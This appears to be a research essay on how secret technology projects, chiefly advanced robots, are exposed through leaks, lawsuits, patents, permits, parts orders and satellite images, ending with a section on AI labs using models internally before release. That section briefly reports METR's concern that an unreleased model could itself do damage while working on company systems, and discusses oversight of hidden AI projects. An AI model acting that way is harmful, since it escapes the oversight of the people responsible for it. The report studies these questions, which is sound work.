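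Using a single p also treats all kinds of secret as equally likely to leak. Someone hired to record household movements can reveal that a laboratory exists and how it collects data, but may never have seen its best robot. An estimate of whether a hidden lead will be disclosed should therefore count in N only the people who know how well that robot works. If there are ten of them and p is 1%, the chance of a disclosure over five years is about 39%, though the laboratory's existence may leak much sooner.

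### The Manhattan Project's leaks

The Manhattan Project kept unusually good records of its leaks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, counterintelligence agents handled over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship* dates the 1,500 investigations to after September 1943 and reports disciplinary action over more than 1,200 violations.

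These counts allow a rough estimate of p. The project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. The 1,500 leaks in the two years until August 1945 would mean a rate of about 0.6% per person per year if the workforce had been that large throughout. The average workforce was smaller, so the real rate was probably higher. The estimate is close to the 1% in the example and more than 1,000 times Grimes's figure.

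Yet the American public did not learn about the bomb until the government used it. Most workers did not know what they were building, so few could have revealed it, and wartime censorship restrained the press. One press report named a secret city, gave its location, identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as the director and suggested that the work involved explosives, but even that did not reveal the project's purpose. A careless remark about a robot laboratory could likewise reach a few outsiders without their realising what it meant.

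The official count also left out the most damaging leaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* describes a page of the project's official history, released later than the rest, that gave a flattering account of the counterintelligence work. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others had passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, so the Soviet government knew about the project while most Americans did not. Similarly, a robot company's rivals may learn its secrets through new hires or shared suppliers long before the public does.

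### Estimates for covert AI projects

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing power China could divert to a hidden AI project, in breach of an international agreement, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. If China began a competent effort a year before the agreement, the group estimates with 80% confidence that it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's computing power for AI. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of open questions. The group says it remains very uncertain and that its members had different intuitions.

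This estimate covers how much a state could hide, not for how long. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also focuses on size. It finds that a site with the power of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could rule out a hidden one with full confidence. It recommends whistleblower programmes as another way to find hidden sites but doesn't estimate how soon someone would come forward.

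Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and concluded that whistleblower programmes are relatively simple to set up but that it is uncertain how well they work. They think success depends on the number of accomplices a project has and their loyalty, which correspond to N and p in the leak formula. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes raising the chance of detection through measures such as anonymous reporting channels, interviews with researchers and sting operations. Governments might use such methods to enforce an agreement, but they have little reason to use them on a company that is legally developing a robot.

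None of these works gives a disclosure rate that one could apply to robotics. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that the risk of a leak rises with the importance of the development as well as with the number of people who know. If so, a company with an extraordinary robot would have a higher p than one with an ordinary robot arm. It would also have more reason to keep N small, so its overall risk of a leak could be higher or lower.

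### How lawsuits force facts out

A court can order people to disclose what they know, whereas a leak depends on someone talking or making a mistake. An American civil case begins with a complaint, which is usually public and sets out the accusations without proving them. The parties can then support their arguments with declarations, which are written statements made under penalty of perjury. In discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Most cases settle before a judge or jury decides the facts.

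Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. It accused Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo engineer, of taking files about lidar, the laser sensor that many self-driving cars use, before he founded a company that Uber bought. Waymo said it had become suspicious when a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email with a drawing of Uber's lidar circuit board. A Google security engineer stated in a sworn declaration that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 files.

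To defend itself in court, Uber had to describe a lidar it was developing in secret, code-named Fuji. The case also revealed an earlier design, called Spider, that Uber had abandoned. Uber told the court that its cars on the road still used another manufacturer's sensors, so the secret lidar was unfinished and not yet giving the company an advantage.

In a preliminary ruling in May 2017, the judge, William Alsup, found strong evidence that Levandowski had taken the files, and ordered Uber to keep him away from its lidar work. But he noted that Waymo had traced few of its alleged trade secrets to Uber's designs. The trial began in February 2018, and the companies settled within a week, before the jury could decide whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million without admitting that it had. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a single file,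 which tracked the progress of Google's car project, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

A criminal case can reveal how many people inside a company know about a project, as happened with Apple's car project. In July 2018 prosecutors charged Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, with stealing trade secrets before a planned move to a Chinese carmaker. According to the criminal complaint, about 5,000 of Apple's more than 135,000 employees knew about the project, and about 2,700 of those had access to its databases. An FBI agent swore to the complaint, and Apple had little reason to exaggerate the count. Zhang pleaded guilty to the theft in August 2022, but his plea did not establish that the employee count was exact.

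If each of 5,000 insiders had a 1% chance of disclosing the project in a given year, Apple should have expected about 50 disclosures a year. News of the project leaked repeatedly, but outsiders learned little about the car itself. So a firm can tell thousands of people that a project exists and still protect most of the design, probably because each person sees only a small part of it.

In June 2025, Tesla sued the start-up Proception and accused its founder, Zhongjie Li, of copying confidential files about the Optimus robot to his personal phones. Li had worked on sensors for the robot's hands. Tesla alleged that he set up Proception within a week of leaving and that the company claimed to have built humanoid hands five months later. By suing, Tesla confirmed that it considered its hand technology valuable and secret, but it did not have to publish how well the hands worked. Proception's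 speed fits the accusation, but an experienced engineer might also have built a first version of a hand in that time without taking any files.

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, sued the company over his dismissal. He alleged that tests had shown Figure's robots could hit hard enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also claimed that Figure had weakened its safety plan after presenting it to investors, and that it fired him for complaining. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false.

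Gruendel was in a position to know the test results, but he had a financial interest in showing that his warnings were serious. If he is right, Figure was hiding a publicly known robot's capacity to cause harm. A former employee could bring a similar suit against a company that had hidden a much better robot, and the employee's lawyers might then demand the robot's test records.

Those records might still never reach the public. Documents that the parties exchange in discovery are normally private unless someone files them with the court, and a judge can seal parts of a filing to protect trade secrets. American courts generally favour public access, so a company usually has to justify sealing, but this is easier for technical details than for most other material. In the Waymo case, the public saw heavily blacked-out filings, and Alsup closed the courtroom for some of the technical evidence.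 A dispute may also go to private arbitration instead of a public court. Google started arbitration against Levandowski in October 2016, four months before Waymo sued Uber.

Lawsuits are more likely to expose a project's existence, code names and staffing than the quality of its best machine. They also require a dispute, so a small team that is well paid, stays together and takes nothing to a rival may never end up in court. Even a suit about something else can threaten a secret, as the F-117 workers' claims about dangerous chemicals did.

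### Agreements, whistleblowers and staff who leave

Non-disclosure agreements lower p by penalising deliberate disclosure. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreement, and that they could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign or broke the terms. After the report, OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms. Agreements can keep people quiet for years, but the agreements themselves can leak. They also do less to prevent accidental disclosures, which made up most of the Manhattan Project's leaks.

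An agreement also can't cover everything. Under American securities rules, companies can't stop employees from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Since January 2026, California law has protected certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Such rules raise p for fraud and danger, but they give no special protection to an employee who tells a newspaper about an impressive robot. Many protected reports also go to officials who keep them confidential, so a regulator may learn of a project without the public finding out.

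Legal protection doesn't remove the fear of consequences either. In the 30 cases, between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously. Many of the whistleblowers turned to more independent outsiders as their cases went on, so a company that handles complaints well might prevent some public disclosures. The sample consists of notable cases, so it probably leaves out many people whose reports were quietly resolved or got no response.

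Staff moves can reveal a project without anyone breaking an agreement. Engineers announce new jobs, and their past work suggests what they have been hired to do, as it did when Caitlin Kalinowski and Chengshu Li joined OpenAI. Such moves are easier in California, where many American robot companies are based, because the state generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar people from working for a competitor. When several specialists leave together, a rival can also ask them why they left, though they may legally be able to say very little.

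People who leave still know what they saw, so turnover increases N even if the team stays the same size. A laboratory with 110 posts that replaces 22 people a year will have 110 former employees after five years. This raises the total time spent keeping the secret over those years from 550 person-years to 825. If p is 0.1% for everyone, the chance of a disclosure rises from 42% to 56%. Former employees may have a higher p than current ones because they no longer depend on the company for their pay, or a lower one because their knowledge goes out of date. Someone who left three years ago can reveal that a robot project existed, but not how good the robot is now.

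## What public records, parts orders and test sites reveal

Even if its staff keep quiet, a company can leave evidence of a robot project in public registers, in suppliers' order books and around its test sites. This evidence is often more reliable than a leak, because officials and suppliers produce it for their own purposes rather than to impress a reporter. But most of it shows only that a project exists or a little of the design, and very few records show how well a robot works.

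### Job adverts and professional profiles

Job adverts usually appear first, since a company needs engineers before it can build much. OpenAI's went up about a month before its robotics laboratory opened. Its advert for a *Prototyping Lab Technician, Robotics* in San Francisco describes building and repairing structures, sensors, actuators, wiring and custom electronics. The work includes "low-volume builds" and rework, so OpenAI was probably making small numbers of prototypes and still changing them. A rival could infer this from the advert, but not what the prototypes could do.

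New staff usually update their profiles on sites such as LinkedIn slightly after the job adverts appear. These profiles can be more informative than adverts because they name the specialists a company has hired. A company can ask its staff to keep their profiles vague, and a dull team name helps, such as the Special Projects Group, where Apple's car engineers worked. A company can also recruit through private contacts or describe a robotics post as ordinary mechanical engineering, though fewer suitable people will then apply.

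Job adverts are a good guide to what managers wanted when they wrote them, but plans change, as they soon did at OpenAI. An advert can also stay online after a manager no longer wants to fill the post, so the number of openings may overstate how fast a team is growing.

### Patents

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing. If a company starts a project in January 2025 and files its first application a year later, the public can read it in July 2027, two and a half years into the project. Patent applications are among the few records that reveal a design, because they must explain the invention well enough for someone skilled in the field to make it.

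An American applicant can ask the US Patent and Trademark Office not to publish an application unless it grants the patent. The applicant must certify that it will not try to patent the invention in countries that publish applications after 18 months, which include China, Japan and most of Europe. That is a serious drawback for a company that hopes to sell robots worldwide. It could instead file later, keep the invention as a trade secret, or file in the inventors' names, so that a search for the company's name doesn't find the application at first.

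A patent doesn't show that anyone has built the invention. In 2016 Amazon patented a warehouse carried by an airship, from which drones would deliver parcels. The patent got a lot of press coverage that December, but Amazon has never shown such an airship.

### Secrecy orders

The American government can also stop a patent application from being published. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office screens new applications and sends sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order. While the order is in force, the office neither publishes the application nor grants a patent, as its notice in the Federal Register (2025) explains. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but the office can renew it annually. According to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, someone who wilfully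 discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

People who believe in suppressed technology often mention these orders, partly because the total is so large. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's figures, lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of September 2024. But the office imposed only 674 new orders in the five years to that date, so about 90% of the total must be older. *Your patent sucks*, a February 2026 video by the patent attorney Hansen, gives a newer total of 6,543 without citing a source.

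The number of new orders rose from 45 in the 2020 fiscal year to 356 in 2024, and the published figures don't explain why. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports that only about 50 of the 600,000 applications received each year end up under an order. That matches the figures for 2020 and 2021 but is far too low for 2024. Still, 356 orders would be only about one for every 1,700 applications.

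Few of these orders could cover a robot that a company developed with its own money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* points out that the government can restrict an invention even when it is entirely privately owned. But the patent office counts orders on private inventors separately, and there were 76 in those five years and none in 2024. Hansen puts the number for 2025 at 18. Sierra IP Law writes that secrecy orders increasingly affect private technologies, but these counts go up and down without a clear trend.

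Some secrecy orders hide an invention only partly. The mildest type bans exports but allows other disclosures for legitimate business purposes, and 145 of the 356 new orders in 2024 were of this type. The totals don't show how many orders concern robots or whether any of the inventions work.

### Radio approvals and road-test permits

Most robots use Wi-Fi or another radio link, and a company must normally get a new radio transmitter approved before selling it in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) publishes the test reports and photographs of the device, inside and out. A company can have the FCC withhold the photographs and manual for up to 180 days and the circuit diagrams permanently. Approval is very good evidence that a product exists, but it often comes only weeks before the launch.

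A robot maker can avoid most of this disclosure by buying a radio module from a supplier that already has FCC approval for it. The robot may then not need its own public filing. Companies can also test prototypes on their own premises without full approval, so a robot that never leaves the laboratory doesn't have to appear in the FCC's database.

Experimental licences, which companies need for some radio tests, come earlier but are harder to interpret. In May 2017 Apple applied for one to test high-frequency radio near its offices in California. Some of those frequencies were meant for 5G phones, so an outsider could have guessed that Apple would sell one, but not when. Its first 5G phone went on sale in October 2020, more than three years later.

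Road-test permits are similarly reliable but appear even later. California's permit of April 2017 showed that Apple had three Lexus SUVs and six drivers for its self-driving tests. It officially confirmed the project, but about three years after the work began and two years after the press had reported it. Because the test cars were Lexuses, observers could learn nothing from them about the car Apple hoped to design. Within about a year, Apple had registered more than 50 test cars. Observers could easily have taken this as preparation for a launch, but Apple never launched a car.

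The permit was less revealing than the figures it required Apple to publish afterwards on how often drivers took over, which were a rare public record of capability. A company can avoid this requirement by testing on private land. Apple reportedly used a former Chrysler test track in Arizona, which a little-known company, Route 14 Investment Partners, bought in 2021 for $125 million. A humanoid robot that stays indoors needs no road permit, so road-testing records are much more useful for cars and delivery robots.

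### Buildings, procurement notices and accounts

A company that fits out a large laboratory may need permits to do building work, supply electricity and store hazardous materials. The permits can become public before the laboratory opens, but they usually show the size of a site better than its purpose. The company can also have its landlord apply, or apply through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

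In 2013, reporters noticed large structures made of shipping containers on barges in San Francisco Bay and in Portland, Maine. They traced the barges to a company called By and Large and then to Google. Google had an old patent on floating data centres, so many commentators wrongly concluded that it was building one. Google then said it was considering using the barge as a space where people could learn about new technology, and later abandoned the idea.

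Procurement notices come from buyers. Public bodies must advertise many of their contracts, but private customers can order robots without telling anyone. In July 2025 a notice from a subsidiary of China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, showed that AgiBot and Unitree had won orders for humanoid robots worth about 124 million yuan (roughly $17 million). The notice was good evidence of demand, but both companies were already selling humanoids openly.

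Company accounts come out months after the money is spent and rarely separate one project from another. Meta's Reality Labs lost nearly $18 billion in 2024. A secret team of 1,000 people, costing $500,000 per person each year, would add $500 million, less than 3% of that loss. A small company would find such a team much harder to hide, but it may not have to publish detailed accounts unless its shares trade publicly.

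Apple's spending on research and development rose from about $4.5 billion in the 2013 financial year to $10 billion in 2016, and some analysts took this as a sign that the company was preparing a major product such as a car. Apple did have a car project, but the spending also covered its chips, phones and watches.

### When researchers stop publishing

Sometimes outsiders learn of a project because a record is missing. Scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938 and published about a hundred papers on it within roughly a year. In 1940, American physicists voluntarily began withholding their results.

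Georgy Flerov, a Soviet nuclear physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. He was right, and his letter came months before the Manhattan Project got its name. But he couldn't tell from the silence how a bomb would work or how close the Americans were to building one.

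The letter's influence is uncertain. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) claims that Stalin promptly set up a programme. But a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of a history by David Holloway says it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, because Soviet spies had supplied much better evidence. Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* that a British report on the feasibility of a bomb had reached Moscow by October 1941. Stalin did not sign an order to investigate a uranium bomb until 28 September 1942, five months after Flerov's letter, and the work began slowly.

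Flerov's reasoning also worked less well for Germany. According to the library's account, he argued that the Germans must be building a bomb as well. Germany did have a uranium project, but Holloway reports that it essentially decided against building a bomb. Soviet physicists had gone quiet too. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated how much uranium a bomb would need, but the German invasion of June 1941 stopped their work before they could publish one of the key papers. An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have inferred a secret project that did not yet exist.

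Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a more recent example. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research to protect its competitive position. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and several rounds of approval.

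DeepMind's publication restrictions were poor evidence that it was hiding a large lead. In another part of the report, relayed by Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind also held back work showing weaknesses in Google's own models. By August 2026 the laboratory had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines in recent months, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). DeepMind may still have been ahead on particular techniques in 2025, but a six-month embargo would hide a result for only a short time.

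A lack of papers is evidence of hidden work only if the researchers would otherwise have published, and a gap takes a year or more to become noticeable. A company can disguise the gap by continuing to publish its less important work. If a start-up has never published anything, the lack of papers barely changes the likelihood that it has a hidden project.

### Parts orders and customs records

A humanoid needs dozens of specialised parts. An electric motor spins too fast and with too little force to move a limb directly, so most joints use a gear reducer, which lowers the speed and increases the turning force. Some joints use a roller screw, which turns rotation into a strong push or pull. Relatively few companies make reducers and roller screws to the necessary precision, so a large order can attract attention.

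An order for prototype parts may not attract attention. Ten humanoids with 30 joints each need about 300 reducers, as many as 50 ordinary six-jointed factory arms. Ten thousand humanoids would need 300,000. Parts orders are therefore much more likely to reveal preparations for mass production than to reveal early research. A company can delay even that discovery by splitting its orders between suppliers or making its own actuators.

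On 15 October 2025, a rumour spread from Chinese social media that Tesla had ordered at least 180,000 linear actuators for Optimus from Sanhua, a Chinese company that already supplied parts for Tesla's cars. City News Service's *Sanhua Denies US$685 Million Optimus Order* (2025) reports that the order was supposedly worth 5 billion yuan. Sanhua's shares rose by 10% in Shenzhen, the daily limit, and by about 13% in Hong Kong. The company denied the report late that night, and the shares fell the next morning.

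The Bamboo Works' *Sanhua denies massive Tesla order rumors after stock surges* adds that Sanhua said nothing had happened that it was required to disclose. This is fairly strong evidence against the order, because a listed company would risk serious penalties by lying to its shareholders about such a large contract. It doesn't rule out a smaller order or samples. Chen and Yin's *Sanhua's Tesla order rumor fuels China's robot frenzy, tests industrial reality* confirms that Sanhua was trying to move into robotics, so investors had some basis for their interest.

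The reported figures should have made people doubt the rumour and ask where the numbers came from. They work out at about $3,800 per actuator. If each Optimus uses 14 linear actuators, as analysts have often assumed, the order would have supplied nearly 13,000 robots, with about $53,000 of actuators in each. Musk has talked of eventually selling the whole robot for $20,000 to $30,000. Early parts can cost far more than later ones, so this doesn't disprove the rumour. Chen and Yin also give the size of the supposed order as 50 billion yuan, ten times the figure in the other reports.

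Customs records can reveal unannounced parts orders. The United States gives companies that sell trade data access to ships' cargo lists, which name the sender, the recipient and the goods. An importer can ask the government to hide its name for two years at a time, and goods that arrive by air don't appear in these lists. In 2024, video game fans used shipping records from Vietnam to work out how much memory Nintendo's next console would have, about a year before the company confirmed it. They already knew that a new console was coming, which made the entries much easier to interpret than a shipment of gear reducers to an unfamiliar company would be.

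### Data-collection sites and accidents

A site where dozens of people repeat household movements all day is easy to distinguish from an ordinary office. Such sites can appear before the robot is ready, because people can record the movements with cameras or gloves. They reveal that a project exists and how the company trains its models. The company can hire the workers through a contractor without telling them who the client is, but a contractor may also be collecting data to sell to any buyer.

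The number of workers is a poor guide to how advanced the robot is. OpenAI had about 100 data collectors, but they were teaching a robotic arm to do chores. A company may need more people because its robot learns slowly, or fewer because its model is better.

Accidents can reveal a project at any time. The F-117 that crashed near Bakersfield is the classic case, but companies must also report some accidents. American employers must tell the safety regulator within 24 hours if a work accident puts a worker in hospital or costs them a limb, and within eight hours if someone dies. California also requires companies to report collisions involving their self-driving test cars. In August 2018, another car hit the back of an Apple Lexus that was moving slowly as it waited to join a motorway. The report confirmed again that Apple was testing self-driving cars but revealed little about how good its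 software was.

Injury reports can also lead people to mistake an old machine for a new one. In December 2023 the press reported that a robot had injured an engineer at Tesla's factory in Texas two years earlier. Some readers assumed the robot was Optimus, but Musk replied that it was an ordinary industrial arm, and Tesla hadn't shown a working Optimus prototype by the time of the accident. Fences and remote controls reduce the risk of an accident, but the law requires companies to report serious injuries to the regulator.

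### Satellite images of China's uncrewed submarines

Satellite images revealed the Chinese navy's large uncrewed submarines to outsiders. Naval News' *China's secret extra large submarine drone program revealed* (September 2022) described two dark objects on a quay at Sanya, a naval base on the southern island of Hainan. They had been there since March or April 2021, about 17 months before anyone reported them. The images were publicly available in Google Earth.

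Size was the first clue to what the objects were. One was about 16 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the other was slimmer and about 18 metres long. They were too small to be regular submarines and too large to be the craft that carry naval divers. The first also seemed to have two propellers side by side, which suggested a link to a smaller underwater drone that China had displayed in 2019. According to the article, the two designs were so different that they might be competing prototypes, though the objects could also turn out to be something else.

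A much larger vessel appeared in January 2025. Naval News' *New Unreported Submarine In China Leaves West Guessing* first ruled out an older Chinese boat of similar size and shape, because that boat's location was known. The new vessel had no sail, the tower on top of a submarine where its crew can stand at sea. This suggested it had no crew, but a submarine without a sail could still carry people, so the article left the question open.

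Naval News' *China Moves Two Super-Sized 'XXL' Uncrewed Submarines To South China Sea* reports that later pictures showed two such vessels off Hainan, each 40 to 42 metres long. The Chinese navy kept them in floating docks, which could carry them out to sea and release them away from other ships. Because this arrangement suits vessels without crews, it convinced the magazine that these were uncrewed. The docks also hid the vessels from people photographing ships from shore, but one dock was new and distinctive, which gave analysts something else to follow.

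The vessels' performance is still largely unknown. Naval News infers from their size that they could carry more weapons than smaller drones, perhaps eight or more large torpedoes, and it found no evidence of nuclear propulsion. It also judges that China is years ahead of Western countries in investment and ambition. China may be ahead in size, but a lead in capability would depend on how far the vessels can travel without help, how often they break down and how well their software avoids obstacles, none of which the pictures show.

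Pictures from the ground can fill some of the gaps. Naval News' *Candid Image Gives First Evidence Of China's Secretive Armed Underwater Drone* describes another drone, photographed under a cover on a truck in a Chinese city. Sullivan (2026), in *Uncrewed and Undersea*, counts at least five models of large uncrewed submarine that China has in service or development. Naval News had already given a similar number, so the two counts may not be independent.

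New vessels still raise the same difficulties. On 31 May and 1 June 2026, satellites photographed another submarine without a normal sail at a shipyard in Shanghai. Its exact shape was unclear, according to The War Zone's *New large Chinese submarine with very unique feature just caught* (2026). Militarnyi's *Satellite Captures Unidentified Chinese Submarine With Unusual Design* reports that there was no official information, but it adds little confirmation because it relays the analysis of H. I. Sutton, who writes for Naval News.

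An older case shows the same limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese Ballistic Missile Submarine Spotted* identified a new type of missile submarine from a satellite picture, but the picture was too blurred to show the hatches of the launch tubes, so it couldn't show how many missiles the submarine carried. US naval intelligence had estimated 12 tubes, while other sources often claimed 16.

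Satellite pictures can also lead to serious mistakes. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the United Nations pictures of trucks in Iraq that he described as decontamination vehicles for chemical weapons. An inspector later said that such vehicles turned out to be water trucks or fire engines. Analysts had misread the trucks' purpose because they expected to find chemical weapons.

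Satellites are nearly useless for finding humanoid projects. The sharpest commercial images show details about 30 centimetres across, so a humanoid seen from above covers about two pixels, while a submarine 16 metres long and 2 metres wide covers roughly 350. An ordinary roof is also enough to hide the robot. Satellites can show a company extending its factory or filling a larger car park, but a company can do either for many reasons.

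### Why a robot's body leaves more traces than its control model

A company developing a new robot body has to buy motors, bearings and metal parts, and buy them again whenever the design changes. It also needs technicians, workshops and space to test robots that may fall over. Some of these people and suppliers work for other organisations, so the project leaves traces outside the company, and it leaves more of them as the company moves from a few prototypes to thousands of robots.

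A new control model mainly requires programmers, data and computer time. Physical Intelligence's π0 has about 3.3 billion weights. If each takes up two bytes, the model is a file of less than 7 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Nvidia reported using roughly 50,000 hours of H100 chip time to train the main version of GR00T N1. A thousand chips could do that in about two days, and at $3 an hour for each chip it would cost $150,000. An AI company can train such a model in a data centre it already uses for chatbots, and even the data centre's owner may not know what the chips are doing.

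Much of the testing can be done in simulation, which needs no actuators or test site. A computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, let them fall millions of times and keep the changes that help them stay upright. Simulation works well for walking but less well for handling cloth, cables and other things that bend or slip, so the company must eventually try the model on a real robot, but it can buy one. Unitree's G1 humanoid went on sale in 2024 from $16,000, so ten would cost about as much as the computer time in the Nvidia example. Many universities and companies buy robots like these.

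The main exception is the collection of training data, but a company might avoid this by using videos, simulated data or a general-purpose model that has already learned a lot about the physical world. If these substitutes work well enough, the company could develop a strong control model and leave very little outside evidence.

A lack of parts orders, permits and factory sites is good evidence against a secret fleet of thousands of new robots, but much weaker evidence against a better control model running on a dozen purchased robots. Actuators are therefore harder to keep secret than a control model, even though a company has more reason to hide them.

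### Which signals come early and which are reliable

The table lists the signals in the order they tend to appear. The 18 months for patents and the 180 days for radio approvals are firm because law or regulation sets them, but the lags for OpenAI's adverts, Apple's permit and the submarines at Sanya each come from a single case. The order of the rows and all the reliability ratings are judgements. To measure reliability properly, someone would have to count how often each signal appears at companies with no secret project, and nobody seems to have done this for robotics.

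| Rank | Signal | When it tends to appear | What it mainly reveals | Reliability as evidence that a project exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job adverts and profiles | Around the start; one month before OpenAI's laboratory opened | Existence and some of the design | Fairly high |
| 2 | Building permits and property records | While the company prepares a site | Size of the site | Low |
| 3 | Data-collection sites | Often in the first two years | Existence and training method | Fairly high |
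| 4 | Missing publications | A year or more after papers stop | Existence | Low, unless the field used to publish a lot |
| 5 | Patents | 18 months after the first filing | Design | High for research, low for a planned product |
| 6 | Company accounts | Months after the spending | Rough scale | Low for large companies |
| 7 | Road-test permits | When tests on public roads begin; about three years for Apple | Existence, and sometimes capability | Very high |
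| 8 | Satellite images | After a large machine goes outdoors; about 17 months at Sanya | Existence and size | High for large vehicles, almost none for humanoids |
| 9 | Bulk parts orders and customs records | Shortly before mass production | Scale and some of the design | High if a supplier confirms the order, very low for a rumour |
| 10 | Radio approvals | Weeks before sale, with photographs up to 180 days later | Existence and appearance | Very high |
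| Unranked | Accidents and injury reports | At any time | Existence, and occasionally a fault | Moderate, because reports may not identify the machine |
| Unranked | Secrecy orders | Only yearly totals appear | The number of restricted inventions | None for any particular company |

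## AI models used inside laboratories before release

Companies that develop the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots routinely use new models internally before releasing them. This is called internal deployment, and the term also covers models that are never released. It is the strongest modern example of how a company could hide a capability, because a finished model doesn't need a factory. Once the company puts the model on its own servers, hundreds of employees can start using it the same day.

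*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that employees may have a more powerful version of a model than customers ever get. In the internal version, the company can leave out the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. It can also let the model read private code, run programs on company servers or start training other models.

A hidden model is also more useful to its owner than a hidden aircraft or robot, because the developer can immediately use it to work on its own software. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI writes about 90% of the company's code. If a model speeds up research, its owner may prefer to keep it from rivals. But AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) puts the cost of training a leading model at close to $1 billion, which few companies can recover without selling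 access.

### What people claimed in 2025, and on what evidence

In January 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which argues that testing a model just before release is too late. By then someone could have stolen it, an employee could have misused it, or the model itself could have done damage while working on the company's systems. METR also objected to laboratories developing models in secret and announcing them only on release. METR was describing possible harms and gave no figures for how long companies kept models to themselves.

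In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues predicted that companies would use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, possibly for the systems' whole working lives. They reasoned mainly from incentives, arguing that a company able to automate its own researchers would pull further ahead of its competitors and would then have less reason to sell access. Their evidence was mostly public statements by companies, such as Google's claim that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and forecasts by chief executives, who have an interest in sounding optimistic. They acknowledged that there is much outsiders don't know about internal deployment.

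The boldest claim that August came from AI Frontiers, which said that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release, and that systems considerably ahead of the public ones increasingly stay hidden. Its main example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. That model wasn't hidden, though. OpenAI itself had announced the result in July, so people knew the model existed and had a good idea of what it could do, but they couldn't use it.

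A company that announces a powerful model and then refuses to sell it has a large advantage in access, but outsiders can take the model into account. The hidden part of its lead therefore ends at the announcement, and only the time before then supports the suspicion that a firm has something nobody outside it has heard of.

### How long the gaps are

The table gives the dates for four models. Where the earliest evidence of internal use is the company's own announcement, the true gap must be longer than the one shown.

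| Model | Earliest dated internal use | First public report | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics model | July 2025 | July 2025, by OpenAI | None by 28 August 2025 | Time hidden unknown; withheld for more than a month |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 26 March, through a leak; 7 April, by Anthropic | 7 April, to selected partners only | Hidden for 30 days; 42 days from internal use to partner release |
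| OpenAI's research prototype | 11 July 2026 | 21 July 2026, by OpenAI | None planned | Hidden for at least 10 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August 2026 | By 1 August 2026, by OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | Time hidden unknown; at least 33 days from internal use to release |

Only Mythos Preview has a firm date for the start of internal use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's technical report on the model, staff spent 24 hours checking whether it was safe to use on internal systems before Anthropic made an early version available internally on 24 February. The employees who trained the model must have known about it earlier. The published test results mostly describe the final version rather than the early one.

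Six weeks is less than the months that AI Frontiers describes, but the public waited much longer than Anthropic's partners. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that Mythos Preview was still not publicly available four months after internal use began. In June 2026 Anthropic presented a newer model in two forms. Fable 5 was offered for general use, with safeguards that block work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, was reserved for a few trusted partners. Longer waits have a precedent in GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released about seven months later, in March 2023.

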